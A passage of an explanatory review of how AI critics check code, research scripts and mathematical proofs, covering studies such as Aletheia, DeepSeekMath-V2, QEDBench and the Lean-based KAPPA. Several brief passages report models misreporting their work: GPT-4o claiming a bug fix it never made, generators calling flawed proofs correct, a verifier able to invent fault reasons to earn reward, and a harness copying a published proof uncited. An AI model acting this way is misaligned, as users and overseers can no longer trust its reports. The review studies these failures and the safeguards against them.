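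If 10 of every 100 submitted programs are buggy, Farrag estimates that either prompt catches about 9.9 of them. The longest prompt wrongly rejects 5.3 correct programs, compared with 3.3 for the other, but it also supplies 9.2 repairs that pass the tests. A developer who reads the diagnosis and tries the fix may find the repairs worth the extra false rejections. A pipeline that uses only the verdict gains almost nothing from the longer prompt, and one that applies the fixes without testing them can damage good code. Of 121 fixes to programs in which Farrag's search had found no definite defect, 35 failed the tests or did not run.

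### What running the code adds

Farrag also tested whether evidence from running the code would make critics more accurate. In one condition, critics were given the program's output on the examples printed in the requirement, next to the expected output. The false-alarm rate under the explain-and-fix prompt fell from 16.0% to 14.4%, and the miss rate fell by half a percentage point. With the corrected labels, false alarms fell by only 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. One likely reason for the small effect is that printed examples tend to cover ordinary inputs, while many objections concern unusual ones, such as negative numbers, repeated values or integers too large for exact arithmetic.

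A critic with permission to run code may run the wrong program. Farrag had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, review 300 HumanEval programs. It caught all 157 buggy ones but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. It issued commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. This tests whether the fix works, but not whether the original program was faulty. Before changing anything, such an agent should run the submitted program on an input that is supposed to break it.

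Jin and Chen's filter runs both the original program and the fix, and in the replication it overturned 62 of 195 false rejections of Python programs. It did about as well with only the examples in the requirement as with the benchmark's full tests, which partly answers the objection that the filter needs a thorough test suite. Most of the reversals came from comparing the two versions on new inputs that another model generated.

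The comparison also supported some of the rejections that the filter kept. In 64 cases, the supposedly correct program and the critic's fix gave different outputs on an input that the requirement allows. According to the requirement, the fix was right in 57 of these cases and the program was right in two.

### Tests that record the bug

When a model writes tests after reading faulty code, the tests can treat the faulty output as correct. Suppose a function should return the median of a list, but for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5. A model reads the code, works out that it returns 3, and writes a test that expects 3. The test passes even though its input triggers the bug, and it will fail if someone later corrects the function.

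Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how often this kind of failure happens. They distinguish triggering a fault (running an input on which the program behaves wrongly) from detecting it, which also requires a correct expected output. They had five models write programs for tasks in four benchmarks, compared the results with reference solutions, and kept 6,066 faulty programs. For each program, fewer than a quarter of the available tests triggered the fault.

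On average, the model-written test suites triggered between 32% and 39% of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%. The results were similar whether the team selected tests to run every line, to take every branch, or to detect small deliberate changes to the code (mutation testing). A suite can therefore score well on the usual measures of thoroughness and still detect almost none of the harder faults.

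The team then hid the code and had a model write the expected outputs from the task description alone. Fault detection improved by about 6.6 percentage points on average. The highest detection rate was 28.6%, up from 1%, so even those tests missed more than 70% of the faults. Only the suites selected by mutation testing improved, which is puzzling because better expected outputs should help any suite that triggers a fault.

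These rates apply to difficult faults, since the team had excluded more than half of the faulty programs it found as too easy to catch. The experiment still supports having the model write expected outputs before it sees the code, as a precaution. Using a different model for the tests may also help, as Zhou did for the review of planted defects, provided the two models do not misread the task in the same way.

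Test suites in established projects have gaps too. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o and two smaller models on 212 small bug fixes and additions to eight open-source C projects. Where the team could run a project's tests, 72% to 87% of the generated changes passed, depending on the model. The team also compared the generated changes with the human-written ones and found problems that the automated checks had missed.

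One task was to fix code that used memory after releasing it. Qwen3-Coder returned the code unchanged, and the other two models made edits that left the bug in place. On a different bug, GPT-4o changed nothing but reported that it had fixed the problem. An unchanged program passes the same tests as before, so the tests can expose a useless fix only if one of them covers that bug. Current models would probably fix more of these bugs, but the tests would still have gaps. Farrag cites a study which found that many patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues, behave differently from the reference patch.

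The human version is not always a reliable standard either. The description of one new function specified a return value of 0 for input of the wrong type. All three models followed it, but the human programmer's version returned −1.

### Research code that runs and is wrong

A lot of research code has no tests, and often nobody knows in advance what the right answer is. A common check in economics and political science is to rerun a paper's code on its data and compare the output with the published tables. But if the code contains a mistake, the published tables reflect it too, so the output can match and still be wrong.

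Suppose a study compares the hourly wages of four people. The two who took a training course earn $10 and $30, and the two who did not earn $15 and $17, so the course group earns $4 more on average. Before comparing the groups, the study's script joins the wages to a file of addresses, in which the person who earns $30 appears twice because she moved house. She now has two rows, so the average for the course group rises from $20 to $23.33, and the difference from $4 to $7.33. The script finishes without an error, and anyone who reruns it gets the published $7.33.

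Errors of this kind are common in published work. The Institute for Replication led an audit of 110 articles published in 2022 and 2023 by 12 leading economics and political science journals, all of which require authors to share data and code. Teams of human researchers did the checking, spending 13 working days each on average. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 85% of the results were computationally reproducible, but that about a quarter of the articles had coding errors. *AI is writing more research code* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026) gives the number as 26 of the 110.

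The more serious errors included large numbers of duplicated observations, wrong labels for who had received a treatment, and statistical models that differed from those in the article. Not all the errors affected the conclusions. The teams probably missed some errors, because only about 30% of the articles came with both the raw data and the code that cleaned it. In 23 cases a team also rewrote the analysis in different software, and found major differences in three of them and minor ones in ten.

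Coding agents that can run their own code may fix visible errors but miss silent ones. Singh and colleagues cite a benchmark of econometric tasks on which agents gave correct results 79% of the time, and 97% when they could run and revise their code. In every remaining failure, the code ran but returned wrong numbers.

Their team built a review tool to find such errors. It is a set of instructions for a coding agent, with more than 60 checks drawn from the team's checklists for human reviewers. In the first phase, after the researcher confirms that the folder contains no confidential data, the agent reads the code and its documentation but does not run or change anything. It reports where each problem is, how much it could affect the research, and who can fix it. The agent can correct mechanical errors once the researcher approves. For other problems, the researcher must first supply a missing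 fact. Decisions about the analysis, such as which people belong in the sample, stay with the researcher.

In the second phase, the agent makes only the changes the researcher has chosen, and version control records them so the researcher can undo them. This gives some protection against the harmful fixes that Farrag observed.

The team tested the tool on a small invented package with three planted errors: a join that can match records wrongly, a command that discards records with duplicate identifiers, and code that computed a different kind of standard error from the one its comment described. The tool flagged all three, along with a file path that would work only on the author's computer. Three errors are too few to estimate recall, and the test did not measure false alarms.

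The agent could warn that the join in the wage example is risky, but it does not open the data, so it could not tell whether anyone appears twice. The researcher would have to check, for instance by counting the rows before and after the join.

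## Checking proofs written in ordinary mathematical language

A critic can do little with an ordinary mathematical proof except read it, because the proof can't be run like a program. Mathematicians leave out steps that their colleagues would find obvious, so the critic must also decide whether a missing step is harmless or hides an error.

### Aletheia's loop

Google DeepMind built Aletheia to work on research problems in ordinary language, without a proof assistant. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe a loop with three parts, each of which makes several calls to a Gemini model:

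1. The *generator* writes a candidate solution.
2. The *verifier* reads the problem and the candidate, and looks for flaws. It does not see the working that led the generator to its answer.
3. If the verifier objects, the *reviser* changes the candidate, which then goes back to the verifier.

The loop stops when the verifier approves a solution. If the verifier approves none within a preset number of attempts, Aletheia stops and returns no solution.

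The verifier does not see the *reasoning trace*, the long text in which a reasoning model tries out ideas before it answers. Feng and colleagues withheld it because they found during development that a model, given suitable instructions, can recognize flaws it overlooked while writing if it reads the finished answer apart from the trace. They suggest two possible reasons. Training may reward models for bluffing when they cannot solve a problem, or many pages of argument for a wrong conclusion may make that conclusion look more probable to the model. The team did not establish which explanation is right.

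With a model from January 2026, Aletheia scored 93% on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a set of 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It returned solutions to 29 of them and scored 96% on those. On FutureMath Basic, an internal set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the questions. Over 82% of its answers were correct, so it solved about half the set. Human experts graded both tests. Aletheia also beat Gemini Deep Think, which used the same base model without the loop, even when Deep Think used more computation.

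In 2025, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a forerunner of this loop, a solver and verifier that they designed by hand using only prompts to existing models. Feng and colleagues credit this pipeline with raising GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to gold-medal level on that year's IMO problems.

### Approved solutions that experts rejected

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which an online database now tracks. In December 2025, the DeepMind team ran Aletheia on the 700 that the database then listed as open. The verifier approved 212 responses, and mathematicians could definitely mark 200 of these as right or wrong:

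| Experts' verdict | Responses | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the approved solutions were therefore wrong. When most candidates are wrong, even a fairly good critic accepts more wrong ones than right ones. The verifier was still useful, since it reduced 700 problems to 212 responses for people to read. Nine of the 13 correct answers were already in the literature, and Aletheia had found five of those by locating the published solution.

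The 50 technically correct responses failed in a different way. Suppose a problem asks whether a set with certain properties exists, and its author took for granted that the set must be infinite. A model can correctly prove that a one-element set has those properties, and a verifier that checks each step against the literal wording will find nothing wrong. Feng and colleagues report that when a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the easiest interpretation, even when an expert would have seen that it wasn't intended.

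Aletheia did better in February 2026 on the first batch of *First Proof*, a project in which mathematicians supply research problems they have solved but not yet published. Two runs with different base models each returned solutions to the same six of the ten problems. Experts judged four of the six solutions correct in one run and five of the six in the other, although they disagreed about one of those five. The published result of six solved problems counts the better of the two solutions to each problem, so a user would have to be able to tell which solution is better to get the same result.

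Nine correct solutions out of 12 is a far higher rate than 63 out of 200. The base models were stronger than in December, but the problems were also more suitable. All of them had a known proof of at most five pages, whereas nobody knew whether the models could solve the open Erdős problems.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains a verifier

Aletheia's verifier is a general model with special instructions. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead trained a model to check proofs, which Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0.

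The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score. During training, its reward is one minus the distance between its score and the expert's, if its answer has the right format.

This reward has a loophole. Suppose the expert gave a proof 0.5 because it skips a case. A verifier that also gives 0.5 earns the full reward, even if the fault it describes is a division by zero that does not occur in the proof. The verifier could learn to guess which proofs are bad and invent the reasons.

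To close the loophole, the team trained a second model, a *meta-verifier*, to check whether the faults in the verifier's report exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians supplied the training data by rating the verifier's reports on the same three-level scale. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented fault could reduce the reward to zero.

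The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. However, the meta-verifier measured this improvement, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Independent ratings by mathematicians would be stronger evidence that more of the reported faults were real.

Shao and colleagues next trained a generator to write a proof and then assess it. The verifier's score for the proof accounts for 76% of the reward, and the accuracy and honesty of the self-assessment account for 24%. If the proof scores zero, the generator still receives 0.24 for rating it zero with a sound explanation, but it receives nothing for rating it perfect. Before this training, the generator tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

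As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to label, so the team automated the labelling as well. The verifier examines each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checks every report of a fault. A proof gets a low score only if the meta-verifier confirms enough of these reports, and full marks only if it confirms none. The process discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. It replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training.

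For the hardest problems, the finished model keeps a pool of at least 64 candidate proofs, examines each 64 times, and revises the best ones based on the faults it found. It stops when a proof passes all 64 examinations or after 16 rounds. In November 2025, this procedure solved five of the six problems from that year's IMO. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs.

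Repeated reading helps most with flaws that the model notices only occasionally. If it notices a flaw in one reading out of ten, the chance that 64 independent readings all miss it is about 0.1%. Repetition doesn't help with a flaw the model cannot recognize at all. The rule can also reject many correct proofs. If a critic wrongly objects in 1% of readings, a correct proof passes all 64 only about half the time.

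### Wrong proofs that critics accept

High scores on a benchmark do not guarantee reliability on hard problems. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading models of November 2025 exceeded 90% accuracy on one set of graded proofs. The team then had GPT-5 judge 48 attempts by a weaker model, GPT-OSS, at two hard problems, 5 and 6 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). All 48 contained critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven. It judged 41 of the 48 correctly, or 85.4% (the paper prints 87.2%), but every proof it accepted was wrong.

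Neither giving GPT-5 a correct solution for comparison nor taking the majority of five judgements fixed the problem. A majority vote removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, so its failure suggests that GPT-5 kept making the same mistakes.

The prompt can matter as much as the model. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a small Qwen model with three prompts on 204 competition proofs, few of which were correct. With a general prompt, the model accepted almost every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a strict prompt adapted from the Huang–Yang pipeline, 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct, but it also rejected 13% of the correct proofs.

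Some of a critic's apparent skill may come from recognizing style. On one widely used collection of graded proofs, a rule that ignored the mathematics was right 65% of the time, while GPT-4.1 was right 61% of the time. The rule rejected every proof about a triangle and accepted the others only if they contained a row of three hyphens. It worked because models often failed at geometry, and because the models that wrote the most correct proofs happened to separate sections with hyphens.

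After the team trained the Qwen model on graded proofs, 54% of the competition proofs it accepted were correct, up from 23%. On a different set of problems, chosen so that style gave no clue to correctness, the share of accepted solutions with the right final answer rose only from 60% to 63%. The team suspects that the model had become more cautious and better at noticing missing justifications, but no better at the mathematics.

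Results are similar for university-level proofs. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared grades from seven models with those of 48 experts, who spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 model-written proofs of 272 problems. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge overall, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of them. Some of these failed proofs were nearly right but had a subtle, fatal gap, so this test is harder than spotting nonsense.

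### False premises

A proof can be worthless even when all its later steps are valid, because it starts by assuming something the problem does not grant. In one algorithms problem in the study, models had to prove a statement about arbitrary graphs (networks of points and links). They assumed that the graph was finite, which made their induction terminate. In a problem about graphs drawn on a plane, models assumed the correspondence they were supposed to prove and ignored the condition that the graph be connected.

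Human graders took off half to three quarters of the marks for such shortcuts. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, model judges often gave partial credit to proofs with false premises or missing assumptions if the argument was persuasively structured. Two judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, also tended to score proofs with denser mathematical typesetting higher. The correlation was weak, and GPT-5.2 Pro did not show it. More detailed marking instructions did little to bring GPT-5.2 Pro's marks closer to the experts' marks.

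A critic has fewer false proofs to catch when the generator admits failure, and the newest models appear to have become better at admitting it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent mathematics. One of its tests, BrokenArXiv, asks a model to try to prove a statement that a recent paper has refuted. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the grader only needs to check whether the model claimed to have one. In the August 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed a proof, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, sometimes did.

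### Correct proofs that critics reject

DeepSeek-V3 rejected 12.3% of the proofs that the experts had passed, the highest rate of any judge in the university-level study. It also accepted 39.6% of those they had failed. These errors partly cancelled out, so its overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest of any judge to the experts' 67.7%. Matching the experts' pass rate is therefore poor evidence that a critic agrees with them about individual proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate of 74.1% implies that it rejected about 9% of the correct proofs.

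Most judges were too generous in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct an unfamiliar object. But in complex analysis, some were harsher than the experts, who accepted standard steps without a written derivation.

A critic has more chances to object wrongly in a long proof, and its standard of correctness may shift along the way. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* tested 24 models on proofs in a very simple formal language. Some models changed their standard of correctness or reversed their verdict partway through an answer. Models also often wrote faulty steps that they rejected when shown the same inference on its own.

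### Checking one step at a time

If a model can recognize a bad step in isolation, one remedy is to check each step separately. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (June 2026) tested this on 21 solutions to problems from First Proof's first batch. Experts considered 11 of them valid and 10 invalid. The paper's agent splits a proof into steps and tries to write out each one in full. For each step, it lists which claims come from earlier in the proof, which come from the literature, and which are trivial background. Any claim from the literature needs a proof or an exact source.

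The agent marks a step as verified only when this longer version is complete. To mark a step as flawed, it must point to a specific error, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem, and then check whether the objection is more than a quibble. A step stays open if the agent can neither complete nor refute it. The agent rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive attempts.

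The study compared the agent with three simpler methods. A verdict on an invalid proof counted as correct only if the critic also located a real fault. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Invalid proofs missed, of 10 | Valid proofs rejected, of 11 | Correct verdicts, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 | 16 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, whole proof, strict prompt | 2 | 3.67 | 15.33 |
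| Codex with GPT-5.4, one sentence at a time | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Step-level agent | 0 | 3 | 18 |

All three simpler methods accepted the same wrong proof in every run. Aletheia had produced it, so Aletheia's own verifier had accepted it too. The agent caught it by examining the outside results the proof relied on.

But the agent did no better overall than checking one sentence at a time. It missed one fewer invalid proof and rejected one more valid proof, and with only 21 proofs, differences this small could be chance. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for dividing a proof into small pieces than for keeping an elaborate record of each step's sources. Mahdavi and colleagues found in 2025 that step-by-step judging lowered accuracy, because their method rejected a proof if the model objected to any step. The newer agent rechecks each objection, which is a sensible safeguard against rejecting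 a valid proof over one mistaken objection.

The agent rejected three valid proofs, all because they relied on unstated conventions. One assumes, as specialists do, that a certain kind of group consists of matrices, although the general definition does not require this. The other two divide by numbers that are always positive in practice, although the problem's wording allows them to be zero. A referee from the field would probably accept these proofs or ask for an extra sentence.

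Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when asked simply to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. The study warns that this result may be unreliable because solutions and discussions of First Proof were already online, and Gemini may have trained on them.

### Grading with partial credit

Olympiad graders award each solution between 0 and 7 points, so a critic must find an error and also judge how serious it is. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and inserted errors that should lower the score by a known number of points, which gave them 48 solutions. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, with large disagreements counting much more than small ones.

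Two human experts reached an agreement of 0.76. Existing grading methods stayed below 0.70 even when the models had a reference solution and the official marking scheme, and the best result without these aids was 0.53. Research mathematics resembles grading without these aids, because a new theorem has no reference solution.

Averaging over repeated gradings changed little. The team had more success with a method in which the model first writes a justification for each of the eight possible grades. It then repeatedly judges how fair one of those grades is, concentrating on grades that look promising or have had few judgements. Compared with a majority vote over 16 gradings, this raised the agreement of Gemini 3 Pro from 0.46 to 0.63 and that of Qwen3.5-27B from 0.41 to 0.57. It did not help DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already at 0.66. The method works only with a reference solution.

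This study appeared in October 2026, but the models it compared are not the newest. On MathArena's current tests, the top score rose in one year from just under 20% (GPT-5) to 80.6% (GPT-6.1 Sol). Most of that progress is in solving problems, so it does not measure how much better the models have become at checking proofs. Still, the figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 probably understate what a critic could do at the end of 2026.

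### First Proof's second batch

In June 2026, First Proof tested four systems on ten new problems, this time running the systems itself and recruiting 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two referees reviewed each of 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. For seven problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. For two more, at least one solution might be repairable with substantial work.

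One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were *harnesses*, which are programs that call public models many times, and were built by university teams. Harnesses could improve on the models they used, but they cost more. The single-prompt system cost $117 for all ten problems, while the two harnesses built mainly on the same model cost about $3,200 and $4,800.

The referees noticed that the solutions often treated routine steps in great detail and hurried through the hardest ones, sometimes with only an appeal to "standard arguments". A critic that gives every step equal attention will therefore spend most of its effort on steps that are correct. This is a reason to ask the critic first which step is hardest, and then to demand a full argument for that step.

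References were a frequent problem even though the harnesses tried to check them. One harness's solution to a probability problem relied on two lemmas that it said followed from published work. The referees could find neither lemma in the cited papers, and they constructed a counterexample to one lemma. Feng and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Aletheia. Once they trained the model to use web search, it seldom invented papers, but it still credited real papers with results they did not contain. So besides confirming that a paper exists, the critic has to find the cited theorem and check that its conditions hold where the proof uses it.

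Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. One copied his argument almost line by line, down to the labels on his diagrams, without citing him. The referees still passed it because their instructions put mathematical correctness first.

### Searching the literature for errors

Mathematicians have also begun using models to check published papers. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes checking a few dozen papers in his own areas. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. One was his own 2023 paper, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found an error in a proof. His co-author had noticed the same error a few months earlier. The theorem still seems to be true.

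He points out that confirming a specific objection can take minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. A critic is therefore useful even if it misses many errors, provided that few of its flags are false. He does not know how many errors the critic missed, and the absence of flags is a much weaker guarantee that a paper is correct than a proof in Lean.

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, reports a larger search in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and colleagues at MathArena had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on the preprint server arXiv and look for explicit counterexamples. They counted only verified counterexamples and sorted them by severity.

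| Worst problem found | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Intent is clear, but the literal statement fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The last row covers 39 papers in the first period and two in the second. At the earlier rate, the second period would have had about eight, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but two papers are too few to show how large it was. The rise in papers without any counterexample is based on much larger numbers.

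Gehrunger thinks it likely that some authors now run an AI check and correct what it finds before posting, which fits what colleagues have told him. He also raises the possibility that models have more trouble finding errors in AI-written arguments, which are more common in recent papers. In that case, part of the fall would come from the critic missing more errors, not from better papers. The kinds of paper in the two samples may also differ. Planting the same types of error in papers from both periods would help separate these explanations, since lower recall on the newer papers would count against the first.

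The counts also leave out faulty proofs of true theorems, such as the one in Castillo-Ramirez's paper, because a counterexample can only expose a false theorem.

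## Checking proofs with a proof assistant

Unlike a search for counterexamples, a proof assistant can expose a faulty proof of a true theorem. Someone must first *formalize* the theorem and its proof, or translate them into the assistant's language. Formalizing a single paper can take an expert weeks, but AI agents now do much of the translation. Scientific American reports that the company Math, Inc. gave its system Gauss only a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and Gauss turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow to verify their own results.

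### What the kernel guarantees

A theorem in Lean consists of a formal statement and a formal proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof justifies every step from the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, so it usually has too many steps to check by hand. Lean's kernel checks all of them. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms used, no matter who or what wrote the proof.

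A file that compiles may still contain no real proof. Writing `sorry` in place of a proof makes Lean continue as if the proof were there, and a file can also declare the hard part as an extra axiom. Lean can list the axioms any theorem depends on, which reveals both. The kernel can also have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, mentions a past "soundness bug", a fault that could let a kernel accept a false statement. Checking the file with a second, separately written kernel gives some protection.

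None of this shows that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. *The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, reports a test of the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

### A proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a paper states that every natural number less than 5 has a square less than 25. A translator writes "less than 5" as "n − 5 is less than 0":

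```
theorem small_square (n : ℕ) (h : n - 5 < 0) : n ^ 2 < 25 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero _)
```

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. No natural number therefore satisfies the hypothesis, and the theorem is *vacuous*, meaning that it applies to no numbers. The kernel correctly accepts the proof in the second line, but that proof uses only the fact that no natural number is below zero, and it would work just as well if the conclusion were n² = 7.

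A missing condition can do similar damage. Suppose a problem asks for a box whose edges and diagonals all have whole-number lengths. If the formal version doesn't require the edges to be longer than zero, a box whose edges are all zero solves it.

### How often statements are wrong

*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents formalize statements faithfully. The system has one kind of agent for statements and another for proofs. The statement agent looks for suitable definitions in Lean's libraries, writes any that are missing, and compares the result with the original text. On 143 problems in theoretical computer science, nearly all its output compiled, but it produced faithful statements for only 57% to 62% of the problems, depending on the model. Roughly two in five formal statements were therefore valid Lean with the wrong meaning. The system still did much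 better than general coding agents using the same models.

OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026. According to a passage from the Xena guide quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in about 38 of these (13%) the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, the main theorem in the code was only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, so this is more incomplete work than mistranslation, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily be misled.

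### Who checks the statement

Yin argues that a proof assistant moves the blind spot in model-written mathematics from the proof to the statement, which a model also wrote. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go further in *The Industrialization of Noise*, listing specification among the fatal flaws of automated proof and arguing that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after people have read, criticized and built on it.

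Moving the problem is still useful, because a statement is usually much shorter than its proof. But the statement's meaning depends on the definitions it uses, so a reader has to check those too. This can be enough work to rule out formalization. Barreto, Asher and Huschenbeth (2026) discussed on a Lean forum why people had graded Aletheia's solutions to the Erdős problems. Barreto wrote that he had pushed for automatic formalization, but that the effort of verifying the statements was a reason not to do it.

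One remedy, described by Chen and colleagues, is to accept a formal statement if it compiles and two other models agree that it matches the source. Human reviewers have validated this criterion, but each verdict still depends on the models' judgment.

If a trusted formal statement already exists, software can check a submission against it. Tools such as Comparator and SafeVerify require a "challenge file", which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof, and test the submitted proof against that file. Rute (2025) warns that the challenge file may be wrong. When two statements are worded differently, a program can try to prove each from the other, but failure may only mean that the search was not thorough enough. A new theorem usually has no trusted formal statement, so these methods suit famous problems and benchmarks better than ordinary papers.

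A model can also translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language for a mathematician to compare with the paper. This only works if the translation is literal. In the example above, a model might translate the hypothesis as "n is less than 5", which is what the paper meant, and the mathematician would miss the error. It is safer to ask for an object that satisfies all the hypotheses, with a Lean proof that it does. In the example, no such number exists, so the failure to find one would reveal the problem.

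### KAPPA, role by role

*KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes free software that uses Claude models and Lean to check statistics papers. The software follows each paper's own argument, so a step that fails can reveal a fault in the paper even if the theorem is true. Most automated provers instead look for any proof of a statement. Chen and colleagues' system, for instance, may choose a different construction from the original if that makes the proof easier.

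A coordinator assigns the work and keeps the records. One of the demonstration lemmas claims that x² ≥ x for every real number x, because x and x − 1 "always have the same sign". It would pass through these roles:

1. The *architect* lists the paper's numbered results, their dependencies and their citations.
2. The *drafter* writes the formal statement, and a separate claim for each step of the paper's proof. Each claim has `sorry` in place of a proof.
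3. The *gate* compares the draft with the paper before anyone tries to prove it. It checks the hypotheses, the constants, the range of each variable and the order of "for every" and "there exists". If the statement passes, KAPPA records a digital fingerprint of it, which exposes any later change.
4. The *prover* tries to prove each step by the paper's route. It cannot justify the claim about signs, so it leaves a gap there and would go on to any remaining steps.
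5. The *issue checker* decides whether the paper or the translation is at fault. Here it proves in Lean that the lemma fails for x = 1/2, whose square is 1/4. A second agent then confirms that the refuted statement is the one in the paper.
6. The *auditor* recompiles a finished proof, compares the fingerprints, and runs a script that lists the axioms, any remaining `sorry` and the hypotheses that the proof actually uses. It also reviews the issue checker's rulings.
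7. The *compiler* gathers material for a report to the paper's authors. A fact-checker then compares every statement in the report with the records.

Each result receives one of four verdicts: verified, verified assuming that certain named inputs are true, issue recorded, or unfinished. The named inputs include theorems the paper cites and facts it asserts without proof.

Lean checks whether a proof is valid and whether a counterexample refutes a formal statement. Lean commands and ordinary scripts show which axioms and hypotheses a proof uses and whether the statement has changed. Models judge whether the statement matches the paper, whether a missing step is harmless, and whether the paper or the translation caused a failure. The verdict "verified" therefore combines a mechanical check of the proof with a model's judgement of the statement. She and Wang print the main statements beside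 their places in the paper so a person can check that judgement.

Writers and reviewers are always different agents, because a writer that has misread a condition may well misread it again when checking its own work, while a reviewer starts from the paper and the draft. The cheaper Claude Sonnet does most of the writing, and the stronger Claude Opus reviews it. A script prevents reviewers from editing what they review.

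In one case, the gate rejected a draft translation for three reasons. The draft contradicted the paper's definition of a quantile function. It assumed a false statement, so a proof of the main theorem would have been worthless. It also gave one variable a range that made a sound step false, so KAPPA might have reported an error in the paper when the error was in the translation.

### What KAPPA found

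She and Wang tested KAPPA on three published papers, using the versions from before the authors corrected them. The agents had no access to the corrections or to the internet, and they found the known error in each paper.

One paper claims that a certain measure of evidence averages at most 1, whatever rule someone uses to decide when to stop collecting data. KAPPA constructed a counterexample based on a single coin toss, in which the average is 5/4.

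The main theorem of a paper on heavy-tailed distributions is true, but its proof drops a term that is never positive and treats what remains as a lower bound. Dropping such a term cannot lower the total, so what remains is an upper bound. In one of KAPPA's test cases, the false inequality would require a probability of at least 5/3. KAPPA also suggested a shorter repair than the authors'.

The last paper concerns Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples. One corollary depends on a condition that fails in some of the cases the corollary covers. KAPPA proved in Lean exactly where the condition fails, and the authors' correction gives the same range. The authors posted the correction in September 2026, three months after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned it in training. However, She and Wang had the correction in mind when they chose which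 parts of this paper to check.

KAPPA also reported nine problems that no correction mentions, and She and Wang confirmed all nine by hand. Most are missing conditions that matter only in extreme cases, but two are theorems that are false as printed. They found no false alarms. The first checks took two to three hours each and cost $36 to $65. KAPPA checked 42 results, including four short papers written for the test. She and Wang consider this too few to estimate error rates.

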